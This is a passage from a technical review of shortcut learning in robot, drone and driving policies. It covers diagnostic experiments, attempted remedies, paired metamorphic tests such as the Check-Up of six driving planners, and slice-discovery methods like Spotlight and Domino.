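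The researchers reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They trained π0, a VLA for robot control, on demonstrations of one object from camera A and another from camera B. When they asked for the second object while using camera A, the arm often reached for the first. Its success rate on such swapped pairings of object and camera was only 20 per cent.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar diagnostic in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. During training, the policy saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. After the researchers swapped the views, an ordinary VLA never completed its assigned task. It scored 0.73 on a measure of how much it carried out the task previously paired with the view, where 0 means not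 at all. This makes it fairly clear that the policy was using the view to choose the task, because a policy that merely had trouble with an unfamiliar angle would still have attempted the assigned task.

The standard LIBERO tests break no such ties, and many policies pass more than 90 per cent of them. LIBERO-Plus is a version with altered scenes. Kim and colleagues report these success rates for policies that had not trained on the altered scenes:

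| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score almost equally on the original tests but differ by more than 12 points when the background changes and by almost 29 points under sensor noise. Lower scores on the changed tests do not by themselves prove that a policy uses a shortcut. Moving the camera, for example, changes where everything appears in the image, so a policy may identify the right task but reach to the wrong place. The swapped-view diagnostic can distinguish this failure from the use of a shortcut, which a success rate cannot do.

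Kim and colleagues propose DILL, which trains the policy to predict a summary of the near future that stays the same when the view, lighting or background changes. DILL did best when the camera moved or the image was noisy, but OpenVLA-OFT did better when the lighting or background changed. DILL's training also included simulated changes of view and image quality, though an ordinary policy trained on the same augmented data averaged 38.2 per cent on the altered scenes, against DILL's 69.1. In the swapped-view diagnostic, DILL completed the requested task in 58 per cent of trials.

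Whether a policy learns the shortcut depends on its vision-language model as well as its training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained seven VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera view. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. The small SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while the larger π0 did. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one from π0, the shortcut appeared. The policy also took the shortcut often when they used Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the vision-language models they tried. A developer who changes the vision-language model therefore needs to repeat the shortcut tests, even if the robot data stay the same.

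### Removing the input that a policy copies

The obvious remedy is to withhold the misleading signal. Lee (2026) tried this in *Aero-VPA* on a simulated drone that had to fly between waypoints in a forest. The policy received camera images, the next waypoint, the drone's measured velocity and its own last command, and it learned from about 5.5 million frames of an expert's flights. On held-out frames, its commanded velocity was typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's, but it completed none of its 60 test missions.

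To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. The right commands for two frames typically differ by 1.13 metres per second, so a policy that relied entirely on the replaced input would change its command by about that much. Replacing the previous command changed the policy's command by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the waypoint changed it by 0.01.

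Lee then trained a version without the previous command as an input. It copied the measured velocity instead, and again completed no missions. Its typical error on expert frames was still only 0.04 metres per second, so testing on the recordings did not reveal the new shortcut either.

Further versions used DAgger, a method in which the policy flies, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and those situations join the training data. The table gives the typical change in command for each replaced input, in metres per second:

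| Training | Last command replaced | Measured velocity replaced | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all inputs | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0 of 60 |
| Imitation, last command withheld | – | 1.17 | 0 of 60 |
| DAgger round 1, all inputs | 0.96 | 0.17 | 38 of 180 |
| DAgger round 3, last command withheld | – | 1.10 | 20 of 180 |
| DAgger round 3, both withheld | – | – | 24 of 180 |
| DAgger round 3, both hidden in half the frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 28 of 180 |
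| DAgger round 3, more weight on changes of command | 0.88 | 0.49 | 28 of 180 |

Withholding both signals finally made the policy respond to the image and the waypoint, by 0.43 and 0.42 metres per second. But its typical error on expert frames rose to 0.31, and it completed fewer missions than the first DAgger policy. A drone needs to know its speed, so that signal can be both a shortcut and a necessary input. The last command also still influenced the policy slightly through a component that predicted the drone's next state.

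A separate safety filter, which keeps nearby obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and overrides dangerous commands, helped more than any of the later training recipes. With it, the first DAgger policy completed 52.2 per cent of missions instead of 21.1 per cent, although more missions ran out of time. The filter made the flights safer without changing what the policy relied on. All these results come from simulation, and Lee trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

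### Hiding inputs at random

Dropout, a milder form of withholding, hides an input in some training examples so that the policy has to learn to manage without it. The results are mostly disappointing, in Lee's experiment and in others. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, dropout helped in MountainCar and Hopper but in only one of the three Atari games. A likely reason is that copying the signal is still the best way to reduce error in every example where it is present. The network can then learn to use the image when the signal is hidden and to copy the signal the rest of the time, and the signal is always present when the policy is deployed.

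Chuang and colleagues compared several remedies in CARLA's dense traffic, all with the same six earlier frames:

| Training | Episodes completed | Wrong stops with repeated frames |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.1 | 40.9% |
| Earlier frames hidden at random | 35.6 | not tested |
| Previous action removed by adversarial training | 31.2 | not tested |
| More weight on changes of action | 41.9 | 23.0% |
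| DAgger | 42.7 | not tested |
| Separate network that predicts the change of action | 52.0 | 16.2% |

The last method, which the paper introduces, uses two networks. The first processes the history and learns to predict a_t − a_{t−1}, the difference between the current action and the previous one. A network that could only repeat the previous action would fail at this task because it would always predict zero. The second network chooses the action from the first network's learned features and the current image. Its training does not change the first network, which prevents it from reintroducing the copied information. The method reduced copying but did not eliminate it, as the remaining wrong stops suggest.

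The researchers suggest that adversarial training failed here because it works poorly with large image inputs. The technique trains a second network to recover an unwanted property from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make this difficult. Gerigk and colleagues use a version of it on robot arms, where the second network is trained to identify the task from the image alone. They report that this often eliminated the camera-view shortcut. They expect it to make the image a less stable guide to the task than the instruction, but not to remove all information about the task from the image.

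### Changing the training data

More data helps only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both cameras, to their real-arm experiment, so that the two sets of recordings had a task in common. The shortcut disappeared, and success on crossed combinations rose from 20 to 75 per cent. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position took less work but was less effective, with 55 per cent success.

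In simulation, they also found that more variety can make performance worse. When they increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave every task its own view, success on crossed combinations fell to zero for one of the models, even though a catalogue that counted camera views would have recorded five times as many.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) compared three changes to the training data on a real arm that picks up objects and places them in containers. The first inserted distracting objects into the wrist-camera images without changing the correct action. The second made the instructions more detailed. The third added pieces of random and failed movements, labelled with what the arm actually did. The tests included 50 ordinary cases and 50 trials for each of two shortcuts. In one shortcut, an object near the wrist camera diverts the arm from its target. In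 the other, the gripper closes on nothing and the arm lifts anyway, because in successful demonstrations the arm always lifts after the gripper closes.

| Training data | Task success | Diverted by nearby object | Lifts after empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| With distracting objects | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| With detailed instructions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
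| With relabelled movements | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| With all three | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| With noise or dropout only | 44% | 60% | 82% |

Most of the success rates have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the three single changes are hard to rank. Their effects on the shortcuts are clearer. Distracting objects nearly halved the rate of diversion but hardly affected lifting after an empty grasp, and the relabelled movements did the reverse. An engineer who tested for only one of these shortcuts could easily conclude that the policy no longer used any.

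Liu and colleagues also distinguish shortcuts that engineers can fix by editing images from those that need recordings of different actions. If the instructed object is always the nearby one, an engineer can edit the images to separate the two cues, and the recorded action stays valid. But editing images cannot add an action that the recordings never contain. For example, an arm that should reopen its gripper after an empty grasp needs recordings in which an arm does so.

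### Searching for the real causes

These remedies require someone to guess which property the policy relies on. Two of the earlier studies tried to find the relevant inputs automatically. Samsami and colleagues compressed each driving scene into 128 numbers and kept those whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. Only two remained, and a policy that used them had over 75 per cent fewer inertia failures and over 30 per cent fewer collisions than earlier methods. But an input can help to predict speed without causing the driver's choice. A dashboard brake light, for example, comes on before the car has slowed much, so it could pass this test unless the brake command is also among the inputs. Samsami and colleagues acknowledge that the method identifies true causes only if it observes everything that might influence the speed.

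de Haan and colleagues tested candidate causes by letting the policy act. They trained one network to work with any subset of its n inputs, which gives 2ⁿ possible policies, and then ran some of them and compared their scores. For Pong, with 30 inputs, there are more than a billion subsets, so they estimated how much each input contributed to the score instead of trying them all. In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes within tens of runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit.

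The search works best if each input represents a single property. Mixing MountainCar's inputs together lowered the score from −137 to −145. The search also needs a place where bad policies can fail safely, since some candidates will ignore what they should respond to. For a car, that means a simulator, so the search can rule out only shortcuts that fail in the simulated scenes.

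## Paired tests that change one property at a time

An engineer who suspects that a policy brakes for painted stripes can run it on two images that differ only in the stripes. If the planned path changes, the policy depends on the stripes, regardless of its average score. Kidd and Spivey's comparison of black clothes with and without reflective strips and the swapped camera views for robot arms were both tests of this kind.

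### The procedure

A paired test has five steps:

1. Choose a property and write down what changing it should do to the output.
2. Change that property in an input, by editing a photograph, re-rendering a scene or deleting an entry from a list of objects.
3. Verify that the edit changed the property and nothing else of importance.
4. Run the system on both versions with the same settings.
5. Compare the outputs.

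Some paired tests change a property that should shift the output in a particular direction. For example, if the engineer removes a pedestrian from the car's path, the car should plan to drive further. Other tests change a property that should not affect the output, such as the colour of a parked car. A test programme needs both kinds, because a policy that ignored its cameras would pass every test of the second kind.

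The general form is *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers developed for programs whose correct output is hard to know. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that gives two different values has a fault. The rule that links the two outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. For a policy π, an input x and its edited version T(x), the relation for an irrelevant change is

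D(π(x), π(T(x))) ≤ ε

where D is the distance between two plans and ε is a tolerance. For the removal of a pedestrian from the car's path, it could be

L(π(T(x))) ≥ L(π(x)) + δ

where L is the planned distance and δ the smallest increase that counts. Neither relation requires the engineer to know the correct path, which is useful because there are usually several acceptable ones.

However, people write the relations and can get them wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds more road users. That is reasonable if the added road users are on the pavement, but not if one is standing in the car's path. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reduces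 the risk of such errors by generating only changes that stay within the operational design domain (ODD).

*AutoMT* (2025) automates much of the work with software that picks a relation suited to the scene from a stored collection, marks the region to change and has an image generator fill it in. Editing a video frame by frame could make the new object flicker, so a second model generates the later frames from the edited one. But those frames are then all synthetic and would differ from real footage in far more than one property. Generating the unedited sequence with the same model would make the comparison fairer.

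### Making an edit and checking it

Yang and colleagues removed pedestrians from real driving images. They projected each person's labelled 3D box into the camera image and outlined the person with a segmentation network. They then widened the outline by nine pixels and filled the area with background from an inpainting network. For the one policy that also uses lidar, they deleted the laser points inside the box. They edited only the front camera's images, so they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the person.

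The researchers then ran a separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, on the images. It detected a person in every original image and in 8.5 per cent of the images from which the pedestrian had been removed. The researchers also made a night-style version of each image, meant to leave the pedestrian visible, and the detector found the person in 89.9 per cent of those. In the rest, the edit may have changed the pedestrian's visibility as well as the lighting.

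Inpainting can also leave a smear that affects the plan. To estimate this, the researchers pasted inpainted patches onto empty road and measured how far the plans moved. They moved 5 to 17 per cent as far as they did when the researchers removed a pedestrian.

When a person is edited out of an image, a detector that looks for people won't report a leftover shadow. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) therefore had five people rate three removal tools from 1 to 5 on realism, completeness and preservation of the rest of the scene. ObjectClear, which can also edit outside the object's outline, averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers still checked every edit by eye and rejected flawed ones, such as those where a vehicle was gone but the red glare of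 its tail lights remained.

Results can also differ by chance, because many policies choose their plans partly at random. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from 210 street images. They ran the driving model Alpamayo 1 with three random seeds and ranked the objects in each image by how far their removal moved the plan. Only 5.7 per cent of objects kept the same rank in all three runs. Many of the effects were probably too small to rank, but a list of "most important objects" from a single run would still be unreliable. An engineer can run the unedited image several times and count only changes that exceed the spread among those runs, or use the same random seed for both versions.

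The same caution applies to text. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning that VLAs write before they plan a path. Any rewording can shift the path, so the researchers subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. After this correction, changing AutoVLA's stated decision moved its path by an average of 0.20 metres on one dataset and 0.26 on another. Deleting the reasoning moved it by 0.45 and 0.67 metres. AutoVLA's path therefore depended more on whether there was any text than on which decision the text gave.

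### The Check-Up of six driving policies

Yang and colleagues call their procedure, published in September 2026, the Check-Up. Each policy plans a path from three versions of a frame: the original (O), the one without the pedestrian (R) and the night-style one (N), which is darker and less colourful, with a blue tint and added noise. The distance between two plans X and Y is the average gap between them at 26 moments, 0.1 seconds apart:

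D(X, Y) = (1/26) Σ_t ‖X_t − Y_t‖

Two displacements follow from this:

F = D(X^O, X^R) and I = D(X^O, X^N)

F measures how far the plan moves because of the pedestrian, and I measures how far it moves because of the lighting. If a policy responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting, F should be much larger than I. The researchers summarise each policy by its average F divided by its average I.

As an invented example, suppose a car is moving at 4 metres per second towards a pedestrian who is standing 10 metres ahead. From the image without the pedestrian, the policy plans to continue at the same speed. This is the *blind plan*. From the original image, it plans to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, and from the night-style image at half that rate. The table gives the planned positions in metres:

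| Time | Blind plan (R) | Original (O) | Night-style (N) | Gap between O and R | Gap between O and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 s | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 s | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 s | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 s | 10.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

At time t, the gap between O and R is 0.8t². The average of t² over the 26 moments is 2.125, so F is 0.8 × 2.125 = 1.7 metres. The gap between O and N is half as large, so I is 0.85 metres and F/I is 2.

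F does not show whether the plan moved in a safe direction. If the policy had responded to the pedestrian by accelerating at 1.6 metres per second squared, F would also be 1.7 metres. The researchers therefore calculate S, the average clearance between car and pedestrian over the plan, and take the difference ΔS = S(X^O) − S(X^R). In the example, S rises from 3.6 to 5.3 metres, so ΔS is 1.7 metres. They count a response as genuine avoidance if F and ΔS are both at least 0.5 metres and F is larger than I. The braking plan meets all three conditions.

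Real plans rarely showed genuine avoidance. The researchers ran six policies on 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, giving 1,476 pairs of policy and scene, or *cells*. Only 35 showed genuine avoidance, but the recorded car was stationary in most scenes, so there was often nothing to avoid. The researchers therefore ran each scene again with the car's speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second, and selected the cells in which the blind plan came within a metre of the pedestrian. Of the 787 such cells across the three speeds, 15 (1.9 per cent) showed genuine avoidance, even though the test was easier at the two added speeds, where there was no night-style plan and the researchers dropped the condition that F exceed I. The median gain in clearance was between 0 and 3 centimetres, depending on the policy.

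The table combines results from two datasets. The first four columns of figures come from street images recorded in Boston and Singapore. The last two rank the policies using the scoring method of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, first on all 783 of its Singapore scenes and then on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

| Policy | Planned distance, relative to human driver | F/I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed | Rank, all scenes | Rank, pedestrian nearby |
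|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 4 | 2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% | 5 | 3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 3 | 6 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% | 6 | 4 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 2 | 1 |

A "collision" here is a planned path that meets the pedestrian's recorded path. Removing the pedestrian from the image changed the collision rates by less than 4 percentage points, and two policies collided slightly more often when the pedestrian was visible. The researchers attribute most of the difference in collision rates between policies to how far each policy plans to drive. DiffusionDrive, for example, plans only half the distance that the human driver covered. Planned distance can't explain all of the difference, because AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5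 plan similar distances but have very different collision rates.

The policies ranked differently in scenes with pedestrians than on the benchmark. AutoVLA fell from first to fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 from third to last, and the rank correlation was −0.09. The researchers also compared benchmark results with how often each policy kept at least 1.5 seconds away from the pedestrian. The correlation was at most 0.43 in absolute value, whether they used the NAVSIM score or the average open-loop error on the other dataset. With only six policies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so these figures don't rule out a moderate relationship, but they give a buyer good reason not to choose a policy by its overall rank.

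### How much the low avoidance rate shows

The Check-Up is open-loop, so each result is based on a single plan rather than a drive. A policy that plans to continue may change its plan a moment later, when the pedestrian is closer, so the 1.9 per cent does not estimate how often these policies would avoid a pedestrian on the road. But the policy would have little time to correct its plan. A car at 8 metres per second that brakes firmly, at 3.4 metres per second squared, takes 2.35 seconds and 9.4 metres to stop, and the blind plans in these cells came close to the pedestrian within 2.5 seconds.

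The added speeds are a more serious problem. They account for 734 of the 787 cells, and most of those cells combine images from a stationary car with a speed input of 4 or 8 metres per second. AutoVLA also receives earlier frames, in which the view barely changes when the car is at rest. The policies were probably not trained on such contradictory inputs and may respond to them oddly. At the recorded speeds, avoidance occurred in one of 53 cells, which is the same rate. But even if the cells were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

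The definition of avoidance can also miss late braking. Suppose the car in the invented example brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but only after the first second. After 2.5 seconds it is 2.25 metres further back than in the blind plan, but F is only 0.48 metres, so the response doesn't count as avoidance. Late braking is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the median change in planned distance was at most 8 centimetres for every policy.

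A different weakness of F/I is that it depends on the strength of the night-style edit. If a milder edit in the example moved the plan by only 0.2 metres, F/I would rise from 2 to 8.5 without any change in the response to the pedestrian. If a darker edit hid the pedestrian from the policy, the night-style plan would match the blind plan and F/I would be 1, however strongly the policy responded to pedestrians it could detect. The values below 1 in the table therefore mean only that this edit moved the plans further than removing the pedestrian did. Manalu and colleagues instead use a blank camera image as their reference, which avoids having to choose a strength but is even less like normal driving.

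The direction of the night-style effect is easier to interpret. In the darkened images, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37 per cent faster, SimLingo 16 per cent and LTF 12 per cent, and all three planned to pass closer to the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant, whereas *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* includes a rule that a car should slow down at night. Planning to drive faster is wrong by either standard. However, the images are mathematically altered daytime photographs without headlamps or street lights, so the policies may behave differently on a real night.

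Faults in the edits probably matter less. An edit that leaves the pedestrian partly visible makes F too small, and one that leaves a smear makes it too large. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits that passed the detector's check, F/I rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1 for every policy.

SimLingo needs separate treatment because it learned to drive only in the CARLA simulator, and the Check-Up tested it on real photographs. Its results partly reflect that difference, and they strongly affect the pooled figures. At recorded speed, plans moved appreciably in 121 cells. The move increased the clearance in 43 of them and decreased it in 42, which looks like chance. SimLingo made 13 of the moves away from the pedestrian and 32 of those towards. The other five policies rarely moved, but when they did, they moved away from the pedestrian three times as often as towards (30 moves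 against 10).

Paired tests can also give a positive result. *Pictura* (2026) moved a pedestrian along a fixed path behind a vehicle and recorded how the probability of braking changed for a policy that used only cameras. The probability rose as the pedestrian came into view, peaked at about 20 metres, where the pedestrian was fully visible, and fell when the pedestrian was hidden again. In closed-loop driving at blind corners, the camera policy approached slowly whether or not a vehicle was hidden around the corner. A second policy, which received information that the cameras could not provide, accelerated when the road was clear.

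### Deleting road users from recorded traffic

An engineer can avoid image editing if the system takes a list of objects as its input. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested models that predict a car's path from a map and the recorded movements of other road users. The researchers could delete a road user by marking that road user's data as invalid, which leaves no smear or shadow.

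The difficult part was deciding which road users were irrelevant. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked everyone who might have influenced the driver. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person had marked them, and on average 13 per cent of road users met this standard. The labels excluded indirect effects. In a queue of five cars, for example, labellers were told to mark only the car directly ahead of the driver, although braking at the front of the queue would eventually affect that car.

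Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. When the researchers deleted everyone who was irrelevant, the average error of the MultiPath++ model rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or 5 per cent. The rise was small because the error went up in some scenes and down in others, and these changes partly cancelled out. The average size of the change in a scene, whether up or down, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5 per cent of the original error. Across the models tested, the average change was between 25 and 38 per cent of the original error. A paired test should therefore measure the size of the change within each pair before averaging.

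The study also shows why the size of an edit matters. Averaged over the models, deleting the relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres. Deleting the irrelevant ones changed it by nearly as much, 0.131 metres, but there were far more of them. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers, the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres.

Some of the remaining sensitivity may arise because the models used other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they also received a map. The researchers suggest this because some predicted paths did not follow the road layout after deletions. Another possible explanation is that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data, so the models were responding to unfamiliar input. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the average change for one model from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, which is consistent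 with both explanations.

### Rendered scenes and written requirements

In a rendered scene, software controls every object and light, so an engineer can change one setting and keep the rest fixed. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues built a tool for this in *3DB* (2021) and used it to test ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. The network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, and suspected that the network relied on seeing the coffee.

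They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7 per cent of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. More water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and more milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". In another test, the researchers covered objects in animal-skin textures without changing their shape. Accuracy fell by 90 to 95 per cent on images that the network had previously classified correctly.

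A rendering may differ from a photograph in ways that affect the network. To check, Leclerc and colleagues chose five renderings of each object that the network had classified correctly and five that it had not, then recreated and photographed them using real objects in a real room. The network's result on the photograph, correct or incorrect, matched its result on the rendering in 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was better for objects such as a bowl and a sandal than for a metal hammer or drill.

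Tests can also start from written requirements. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) used rules, for example that the car shall not accelerate "if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane". They based several of the rules on Virginia's traffic law. For each rule, they selected the training images that met its condition, adapted an image generator to them and produced thousands of new images. They then ran the system on the new images and checked whether its output was what the rule required.

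The tests produced failures for 17 of 19 requirements on three datasets, one of which came from simulated driving. The researchers estimate that false alarms, in which the generated image did not meet the condition, made up less than 11.5 per cent of tests for every requirement they checked by hand. But for one requirement, all 30 of the failures they inspected were false alarms. The car was supposed to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead, and all 30 images had a vehicle within that distance. After the researchers changed the generator's training images, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false alarm. Tests of another requirement, that the car should slow for a red or yellow light, failed very often because many of the lights were far down the road. That requirement needed correcting, for example by adding a maximum distance.

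These tests check single images against a rule. A failure doesn't show which property of the image caused it, so the engineer still needs a paired test. The generator also learns from the system's own training data, and Mozumder and colleagues found that its images had nearly the same mix of listed features as that data. This makes the images realistic, but if pedestrians and painted crossings always appear together in the training data, they will probably appear together in the generated tests too.

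### Choosing what to change

All these methods can test a property only after someone proposes it. The Check-Up covers pedestrians and lighting because the researchers chose them. If one of the six policies relied on road markings, neither edit would reveal it. 3DB can search thousands of combinations, but only of settings the user has defined. The liquid in the mug became a setting after a researcher looked at the training photographs and wrote the code to render it.

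Changing one property at a time can also miss a dependence when two cues have the same effect. Suppose a policy stops for either a red light or a person on the crossing, and an image contains both. Removing only the person leaves the plan unchanged, and so does removing only the light, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The engineer has to remove both to see the effect. Panda and colleagues see this as a basic limit of removing single objects, since real junctions often have several reasons to stop. The Check-Up partly avoids it by selecting cells in which the blind plan came close to the pedestrian, because nothing else in those images had made the car stop. Testing every pair of properties takes many more edits, since 20 candidates give 20 single edits per image but 190 pairs.

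Engineers can find candidate properties in crash reports and training data, or with methods that group a system's errors or examine the network itself. Testing a candidate can require little data. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames were enough to establish, for every policy, that the night-style edit moved the plans further than removing the pedestrian did. Establishing whether a policy became safer in response to a pedestrian took more frames, from 57 to an extrapolated 1,326, because few frames contained a pedestrian who required a reaction.

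## Finding groups of errors in test data

An engineer running a paired test must choose a property to change, and the system's past errors can suggest one. If a pedestrian detector misses 150 people in a set of recordings, an engineer can look through the images for what those people have in common. *Slice discovery* automates part of this work. The software looks for slices, or groups of cases that share a property, with an unusually high error rate, even if nobody has recorded that property.

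*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice S by the condition

E[ℓ | S] > E[ℓ] + ε

where ℓ is the loss (a measure of how wrong an output is), E is an average and ε is a chosen margin. It also asks for slices that are as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret them. The method has four steps:

1. Embed each test case. A network turns the case into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and similar cases get similar numbers.
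2. Group the cases by their embeddings, their correct answers and the system's errors.
3. Describe each group in words, such as "pedestrians with reflective strips".
4. Check on fresh data that the system does worse on cases that match the description.

The test cases have to come from outside the training data, because deep networks often fit that data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group.

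### Spotlight and Domino

An early method came from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*. It takes its embeddings from the last hidden layer of the network under test and searches them for a region of high loss. A spotlight with centre μ and sharpness τ gives case i, with embedding x_i, the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

Each example i has a weight k_i, which is 1 at the centre of the spotlight and falls to 0 further out. The software moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average of the losses ℓ_i, Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, while keeping the total weight Σ k_i at or above a minimum S.

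Suppose a detector misses 30 people in 1,000 frames. Eighteen of the misses lie in a region of 20 frames that show reflective strips, and the other 12 are scattered. If the spotlight's minimum size, S, is 20, the best spotlight covers those 20 frames, where the error rate is 90 per cent. If S is 1, the spotlight could cover any single miss, which would give an error rate of 100 per cent but reveal no pattern.

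d'Eon and colleagues ran the search on a network that predicted the perceived gender of faces. Five spotlights picked out side views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, although the search had no labels for age or race. In a collection of Amazon reviews, a spotlight found Spanish reviews, which a classifier trained on English consistently rated as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, so reading the worst errors one by one would not have revealed this.

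Relying on the network's own hidden layer is a weakness when the network has learned a shortcut. If a policy brakes for painted stripes, that layer may mostly record whether there is paint. Suppose the data include 1,000 frames of unpainted road, 50 of them with a person in the car's path. The policy fails in all 50, but if the layer places them among the 950 empty frames, the error rate in that region is only 5 per cent. d'Eon and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

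Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took the embeddings from a separate model instead. For ordinary photographs this was CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions to give a picture and a matching phrase similar embeddings. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups, by maximising

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(z_i | S_j) [P(y_i | S_j) P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

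Here z_i is the embedding of case i, y_i is the correct answer, ŷ_i is the system's output, and S_j is the j-th group. The exponent γ sets how much weight y_i and ŷ_i get relative to the embedding.

Suppose a frame looks twice as typical of group A as of group B. The car failed to brake in this frame, as it did in 10 per cent of the frames in A and 90 per cent of those in B, and the groups are otherwise equal. With γ at 0, only appearance counts, so the frame belongs to A with probability 2/3. With γ at 1, the weights are 2 × 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.9 for B, so the frame belongs to B with probability 0.82. A high γ therefore gives groups with more consistent errors, but their members may look less alike.

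To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's examples and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed pedestrians might be "pedestrian".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But in photographs where a correlation caused the poor performance, as with a shortcut, a much simpler method did better. It only groups cases by correct answer and output, for example putting all the missed pedestrians together. This is probably because, when one shortcut causes most errors of a certain type, a list of those errors already shows the pattern.

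Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, found a similarly modest gain when they applied Domino to chest X-rays. They planted a problem by training classifiers on data in which X-rays with tubes and other devices usually showed no collapsed lung. On average, 57 per cent of the ten most typical images in the discovered group showed the planted problem, compared with 47 per cent of all misclassified images. Adding recorded details of how each X-ray was taken raised the figure to 64 per cent. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers reported the best of up to five groups, and an engineer who doesn't already know the problem can't tell which group that is.

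The words can also describe something that tends to occur with the real property, rather than the property itself. In another of their experiments, the planted problem affected X-rays taken from the front, and the most distinctive word was "portable". The researchers recognised the link between portable X-rays and that view, but someone without medical knowledge could easily have missed it.

### Waterbirds and planted correlations

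Many of these methods use the Waterbirds benchmark, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but in the training pictures the background usually matches the bird, so the classifier can do well by recognising water. The benchmark has two known error slices, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The usual score is *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that belong to the known slice.

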